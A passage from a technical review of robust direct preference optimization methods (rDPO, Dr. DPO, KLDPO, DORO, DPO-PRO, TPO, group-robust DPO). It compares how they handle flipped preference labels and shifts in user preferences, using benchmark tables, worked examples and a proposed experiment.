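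The main test flips 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark. It reports the mean and standard deviation of win rates over three seeds, meaning three runs with different random choices:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 ± 0.9 | 46.3 ± 1.2 |
| cDPO | 60.5 ± 0.3 | 46.9 ± 0.8 |
| rDPO | 62.1 ± 0.9 | 50.4 ± 1.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 52.5 ± 0.8 |
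| PORT | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 53.6 ± 1.4 |

On Qwen, PORT is level with SamS, a method that schedules which pairs to train on and scored 53.8.

Another test on HH-RLHF varied how labels were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped uniformly, Dr. DPO's win rate was 8.4 points above DPO's. When the chance of a flip depended on the reward gap between the two responses, so that near-ties flipped most often, the lead shrank to 5.0 points. Dr. DPO's weighting could explain this, because at β′ = 1 it gives near-ties the most weight.

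*PORT* also gives a theoretical condition for when reducing weights should help. For uniform flips, its guarantee holds only if the flip rate exceeds the average of 1 − p on true labels. At the start, that average is 0.5, so no flip rate below one half meets the condition, and reducing weights removes more correct signal than noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the model must first reach an average p above 0.8 on true labels. Dr. DPO and ROPO fit this condition fairly well, since they start with equal weights and suppress a pair only once the model's ranking contradicts the label.

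None of these comparisons includes KLDPO or another worst-case method. As a rough theoretical guide, if everyone prefers the same answer and 40% of labels are flipped, DPO settles at a probability of 0.60 for that answer, while KLDPO settles at 0.55 with τ = 1 and 0.51 with τ = 0.1. All three still rank the right answer first, but at 0.51 a small training error could reverse the order. I expect KLDPO to be less accurate than DPO in such a test.

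### Random flips and majority judges

The main tests in all four papers flip every label with the same probability. The proofs behind rDPO, ROPO's bounded term and Dr. DPO's default setting cover this kind of error, so the tests favor these methods. Wu and colleagues tried to imitate ambiguity by masking or replacing 5–15% of tokens, and Dr. DPO's accuracy lead fell to between 0.4 and 1.8 points. But damaging the text doesn't make people disagree about which answer is better. A shared bias, such as annotators consistently choosing the longer answer, would be a harder test.

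The evaluations also can't reveal harm to a minority. For Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues ask GPT-4 for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". Suppose 75% of people prefer a cautious answer, one model always gives it, and another gives it three times in four. A judge following that prompt would score the first model at 62.5%, counting ties as half, even though a quarter of users would prefer the second model's answer whenever the two differ.

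Comparing scores across papers is risky. For example, cDPO beats DPO in PORT's tests but loses badly to it in Qu and colleagues'. The judges, models and treatment of ties differ, and the main tables in the three other papers give single scores without error bars. Despite these differences, rDPO and Dr. DPO beat plain DPO wherever these papers compare them with 30% or 40% of labels flipped. At 20%, which is closer to plausible error rates, rDPO's results are mixed.

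### Crossing flips with a preference shift

In their KLDPO tests, Xu and colleagues changed the users' preferences, which the tests above keep fixed, but did not deliberately flip labels. A developer may face both changed preferences and flipped labels, and the two problems interact.

The example of cautious and blunt answers shows how. Suppose 75% of people prefer the cautious answer, and annotators flip either none or 20% of the labels. The earlier formulas give each method's average loss on users' true preferences, both when users resemble the annotators and when the shares reverse:

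| Method | No flips, same users | No flips, shares reverse | 20% flipped, same users | 20% flipped, shares reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| rDPO, correct ε | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Flipped labels weaken DPO's preference for the majority's answer, which happens to protect it if the majority and minority shares reverse. rDPO corrects for the flips and so loses that protection. It would rank above KLDPO in a test with only flips, but below it in a test with only a shift.

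An experiment could check whether real training follows these predictions. Two scoring functions would stand in for two groups of users, one that likes caution and one that likes bluntness. The first would label 75% of the training pairs and the second 25%. The experimenters would then flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of all labels at random. After training, they would score the models with the same two functions and report results for each group separately and for 75–25, 50–50 and 25–75 mixes. A second round could concentrate the flips on near-ties.

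If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, a preference probability of 0.75 at β = 0.1 makes the trained model about 59,000 times as likely to give the first answer as the second. Its answers would look just like those of a model with a preference probability of 0.90. The experiment should therefore score predicted preferences as well as written answers, and include some runs with β near 1.

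Testing five methods (DPO, KLDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and the ROPO loss) at four flip rates with five seeds takes 100 training runs for each value of β. The preference shift requires no extra runs because it changes only how the experimenters score the finished models.

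## Attempts to resist wrong labels and prepare for shift together

rDPO resists random flips but not a preference shift, while KLDPO prepares for a shift but lets a few flipped pairs dominate its training. Researchers have looked for methods that do both jobs. Some drop the worst-fitted examples before applying worst-case weights. Others let the adversary change labels but not the mix of pairs, or weight whole groups of people instead of single pairs.

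### Dropping the worst pairs first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, started from a problem that wrong labels cause in ordinary classification. A developer who wants a model to work for every group, but doesn't know which examples belong to which group, can minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss on the worst-fitted share α of the data. If the smallest group makes up 10% of the data, its average loss can't exceed that of the worst-fitted 10%, so a low CVaR at α = 10% protects it. But if 20% of the labels are wrong, the worst-fitted 10% may consist entirely of mislabeled examples.

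Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples using ordinary training, CVaR and another form of DRO, and measured accuracy overall and on the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated while their losses fell steadily. The team then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, the DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the team then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training did only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and less stable.

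Some of the 1,000 removed examples were probably hard but correct, so the removal step doesn't show that they were errors. Removing them also made the last test harsher, because with few hard examples left, more of the extra weight went to the flipped ones. The test still shows directly that wrong labels can hurt worst-case training far more than ordinary training, an effect the KLDPO experiments didn't test for.

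Their remedy, DORO, solves

min over models of [ min over ways to remove a share ε of the data of [ max over distributions near the rest of the average loss ] ]

The algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the share ε with the highest losses, and takes a training step on the worst-case loss of the rest. The developer chooses ε, which should be at least the true error rate. This approach is optimistic about errors made before training and pessimistic about changes that come after it, which fits the order of moves that Blanchet and colleagues describe.

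With ε at 25%, DORO would drop pair D from the four-pair example. Using KLDPO's weights at τ = 1 for the worst-case step, the shares of the total gradient weight are:

| Pair | Plain DPO | KLDPO | KLDPO after dropping D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| B | 22% | 4% | 26% |
| C | 32% | 11% | 71% |
| D | 41% | 84% | 0% |

C now has 71% of the weight. A developer would want this if D's label was flipped and C is correct but hard. If instead C's label was flipped and D is the hard pair, the combined method is the worst of the three, because it discards the useful pair and gives most of the weight to the wrong label. Likewise, in one of KLDPO's batches of 128 pairs, an ε of 10% would remove 12 pairs, and at a temperature of 0.005 the thirteenth-worst pair could then dominate the batch.

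When people disagree about the same prompt, filtering and worst-case weighting work against each other, because filtering removes minority labels and worst-case weighting gives the remaining ones more influence. On a large set of similar prompts with a 75–25 split, dropping a sixth of all the pairs leaves nine majority labels for every minority one. KLDPO at τ = 1 then takes the square root of those odds and settles at 3 to 1, or 0.75, the same result as plain DPO on the unfiltered pairs. The combination can only help if the wrong labels have higher losses than the pairs that matter for the shift.

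*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows that DORO's filter can fail at a much simpler task, estimating a mean. Suppose 90% of the data are random points around zero in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The other 10% are errors, all at a single point 100 units from zero. In so many dimensions, nearly every clean point is also about 100 units from zero, but each in a different direction. The average of all the data is therefore 10 units from zero, toward the errors. The errors are 90 units from that average and the clean points about 100. The filter drops the farthest points, so it removes clean points and keeps every error. The estimate moves from 10 to about 11 and stays there.

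The errors survive because they are consistent with each other and have already shifted the estimate toward them. Annotators who consistently favor longer answers could shift a language model in the same way, but random flips would not. The counterexample is therefore a stronger objection to using DORO against a shared bias than against random flips.

Zhai and colleagues give a guarantee for the exact solution of their problem, but not for the algorithm. As Li and colleagues restate it for CVaR, the worst-case loss on clean data is within 4s√ε/α of the best possible, where s is the root-mean-square loss. If s is 1, 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2) and the smallest group is a quarter of the data (α = 0.25), the bound is about 7, ten times the loss of a model that guesses at random.

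Li and colleagues replace the filter with a robust estimate of the mean, which detects directions in which the data vary suspiciously. They prove that their method's error is at most proportional to √ε. The proof covers logistic regression, so it might extend to DPO when training changes only a final layer, but it doesn't cover a full language model. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO outperformed DRO on three classification tasks, none of which involved preference pairs. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) also adds a filter for poorly fitted observations to a cautious objective, so its method depends on whether a poor fit indicates an error.

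### An adversary that can only change labels

KLDPO's adversary can concentrate weight on a single pair. DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps the mix of pairs fixed and lets the adversary change only the assumed probability that people prefer one response to the other.

Suppose a share q of judges prefers the first of two responses, and let M be the model's margin in favor of that response. With L(M) = −log σ(M), the average DPO loss is qL(M) + (1 − q)L(−M). The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

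(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

so it can move q by at most c = √(ρq(1 − q)). Since L(−M) − L(M) = M, the move changes the loss by −(p − q)M. The worst move is therefore the largest one against the model's current preference. Unless p reaches 0 or 1 first, this gives

DPO-PRO loss = qL(M) + (1 − q)L(−M) + c|M|

The extra term penalizes confidence, most heavily when the judges split evenly. After training, the model's preference probability is q shifted toward 0.5 by c, or exactly 0.5 if c is large enough to close the gap. At ρ = 0.1, the probability is 0.5 for any split closer than about 65–35. ROPO does nearly the opposite, turning a 60–40 split into a probability of 0.88.

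Most preference datasets record only one label per pair. With one label, q is 0 or 1, c is 0, and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO, so it would not change any weight in the four-pair example. The method needs several votes per pair, or a probability from a reward model or an AI judge. When neither is available, the paper suggests smoothing the labels first.

*TPO* handles single labels directly. Its adversary may flip the recorded label with any probability up to ρ. A flip probability of e adds em to the loss, where m is the margin for the recorded winner. The adversary therefore uses all of ρ when m is positive and none of it when m is negative:

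TPO's label-level loss = L(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

cDPO adds εm at every margin, so TPO's loss amounts to one-sided label smoothing. At ρ = 0.2, pair A's weight is −0.08, as under cDPO, but C and D keep their full DPO weights of 0.73 and 0.95. Both methods stop at a margin of 1.39, or a probability of 0.8. If D is a flipped pair with no similar pairs to offset it, TPO pushes it toward the wrong answer as hard as DPO does at first, but stops at 0.8.

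*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss in a different way. Its adversary changes the ranking of a whole list of responses, and the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own. With two responses, the formula reduces to TPO's.

The table shows where each method settles on a large set of similar prompts. The DPO-PRO column assumes that the dataset records the split for each pair.

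| Share of labels for an answer | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | TPO's label part, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The two ρ's measure different things, so only the pattern down each column is comparable. All three robust methods make the model less sure of the majority's answer, which helps if preferences shift. In the 75–25 example, if the shares reverse among users, DPO-PRO's loss is 0.83 and TPO's is 0.94, against 1.11 for DPO. But if the 25% are errors, the flipped labels have already weakened the preference, and these methods, like cDPO, weaken it further. DPO-PRO's loss is then 0.49 and TPO's is 0.39, against 0.29 for DPO.

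The two aims still conflict when the adversary can change only labels, but this restriction limits the damage from any one pair. Under both methods, a pair's gradient weight never exceeds 1, so a flipped pair can't dominate a batch's gradient as it can in KLDPO.

### How DPO-PRO and TPO performed

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with the small model Phi-3-mini. The researchers took the true preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed each one with the probability of the opposite preference to simulate flipped labels. Each cell in the results gives the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

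| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

The paper's text says DPO-PRO beats the other methods on the reward-model measures at every noise level. Its table contradicts this at 30% noise, where Dr. DPO comes first and DPO second on both measures shown here.

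DPO-PRO wins when 60% of the labels are flipped, but at that rate a pair on which everyone agrees becomes a 40–60 split in favor of the wrong answer. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats every split that close as a tie, so its best solution is to learn nothing from any pair. That is sensible when the data are misleading, but it is weak evidence of how the method performs with a realistic share of errors.

In the paper's second test, language models wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers a health program in India should call. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Flipping labels should not nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these scores probably depend a lot on chance or on how far each model moved from its starting point.

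For TPO, the team built a test of preference shift from the Emotion dataset, much as Xu and colleagues did for KLDPO. *TPO* combines the label-level penalty with small changes to the prompt embeddings and with weights on groups of pairs. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of test pairs ranked correctly after a preference shift was:

| Method | All pairs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9 | 78.2 |
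| Dr. DPO | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| WDPO | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| TPO, label part only | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Full TPO | 85.4 | 82.3 |

The label part, designed for this kind of shift, gained 0.4 points over DPO across all pairs. The prompt part gained 2.1 points and seems to account for most of the full method's lead. Dr. DPO did worse than DPO under the shift, as theory predicts, though by less than a point across all pairs.

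The team also tested TPO with only its label part, after flipping 10–40% of training labels. rDPO did best against random flips, even though the team tried no ε above 0.2. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest winners, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. The team chose each method's settings using clean validation labels, which developers rarely have.

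A plain DPO baseline in the TPO paper supports the suspicion that a higher β gives plain DPO much of KLDPO's benefit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO for one epoch at β = 0.1, scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard math. In Xu and colleagues' comparison at β = 0.01, DPO scored 62% and 3%, and KLDPO scored 72–75% and 22–24%, though the data and the length of training also differed. TPO's best IFEval score on the same model was 79.6%.

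The DPO-PRO paper uses the same flipped labels to represent both wrong labels and a change in users, while the TPO paper tests the two problems separately. Neither paper tests flipped labels in combination with a separate change in users.

### Weighting groups of people

If a dataset records which group each annotator belongs to, a developer can prepare for a change in the mix of groups without singling out individual pairs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the average DPO loss of the worst-off group:

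min over models of [ max over groups of the group's average DPO loss ]

Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a pair, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with the pair's loss, and rescales the weights to total 1. It then trains on the pair using the group's weight. The factor also corrects for group size, so that drawing fewer pairs from a small group doesn't reduce the group's influence. In tests on survey data about global opinions, they report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller gaps between groups.

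Knowing the groups makes wrong labels much less harmful. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, the worst-fitted 10% of pairs may all have flipped labels, but in a known group that makes up 10% of the data, only about 20% of pairs do. Within the group, D's weight is still 1.3 times C's, as under plain DPO. A single flip also hardly affects the group's weight, because flipping the label of a pair with a margin of 3 adds 3 to its loss, which raises the average loss of a 1,000-pair group by only 0.003.

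Averaging over a group reduces the effect of chance in which labels flip, but the flips still change the average loss. With a flip rate of ε, a group whose true margins are all m has an average loss of L(m) + εm. At ε = 0.2, this is 0.57 for a group with margins of 0.5 and 0.65 for one with margins of 3. The second group would get the extra weight because its loss is higher, even though the model fits its true labels much better.

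Ramesh and colleagues add the annotator's group to the prompt, which lets the model learn a different answer for each group. If one group always prefers the cautious answer and the other the blunt one, a model given the group can satisfy both. Without that information, the model minimizes the worst group's loss by assigning each answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred, whatever the groups' sizes. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with ordinary training.

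### When label quality differs or groups are unknown

Suppose two groups each agree completely among themselves, but annotators flip 30% of the labels in one group and none in the other. The best possible average loss on the noisy group's labels is 0.61, so that group stays the worst-off however long training lasts. The clean group's loss falls below 0.61 once the model gives that group's preferred answers a probability of 0.54. After that, its loss no longer affects the objective, and the group with the worst labels takes almost all the weight. A group whose members honestly disagree would have the same effect.

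*TPO* lets developers set a separate ρ for each group, but a higher ρ for the noisy group would make this problem worse by raising the group's loss, and so its weight. rDPO's correction seems more suitable, because a group's average rDPO loss estimates its loss on clean labels. A developer could apply rDPO within each group, using that group's flip rate, and apply worst-case weighting across groups. This would resist random errors and prepare for a change in the mix of users, though the groups would have to be large enough for the noise in rDPO's estimates to average out.

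Estimating each group's flip rate is the hard part. One way is to have several members of a group judge the same pairs and infer the rate from how often they disagree. Differences of opinion and near-ties would inflate the estimate, so this works best on questions with a right answer.

The annotator reliabilities that *RE-PO* estimates are another option. But if the model has mostly learned the majority's preferences, the method would treat a consistent minority as unreliable and down-weight the group that needs protection. Estimating reliability separately within each group, with a model that takes the group as input, would reduce that risk.

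Many datasets don't record groups. For its Emotion tests, the TPO team created six groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and responses. These clusters reflect what a text is about rather than who judged it, so two people who disagree about the same pair end up in the same cluster. When the team changed the mix of clusters at test time, group weighting alone barely helped the worst-off cluster. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on that cluster was 76.8% with group weighting and 76.2% with DPO. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 83.4% with both methods. TPO also limits how far the group weights can move from the training proportions, which may explain part of the weak result. Anonymous annotator identifiers would give developers a better basis for finding groups.
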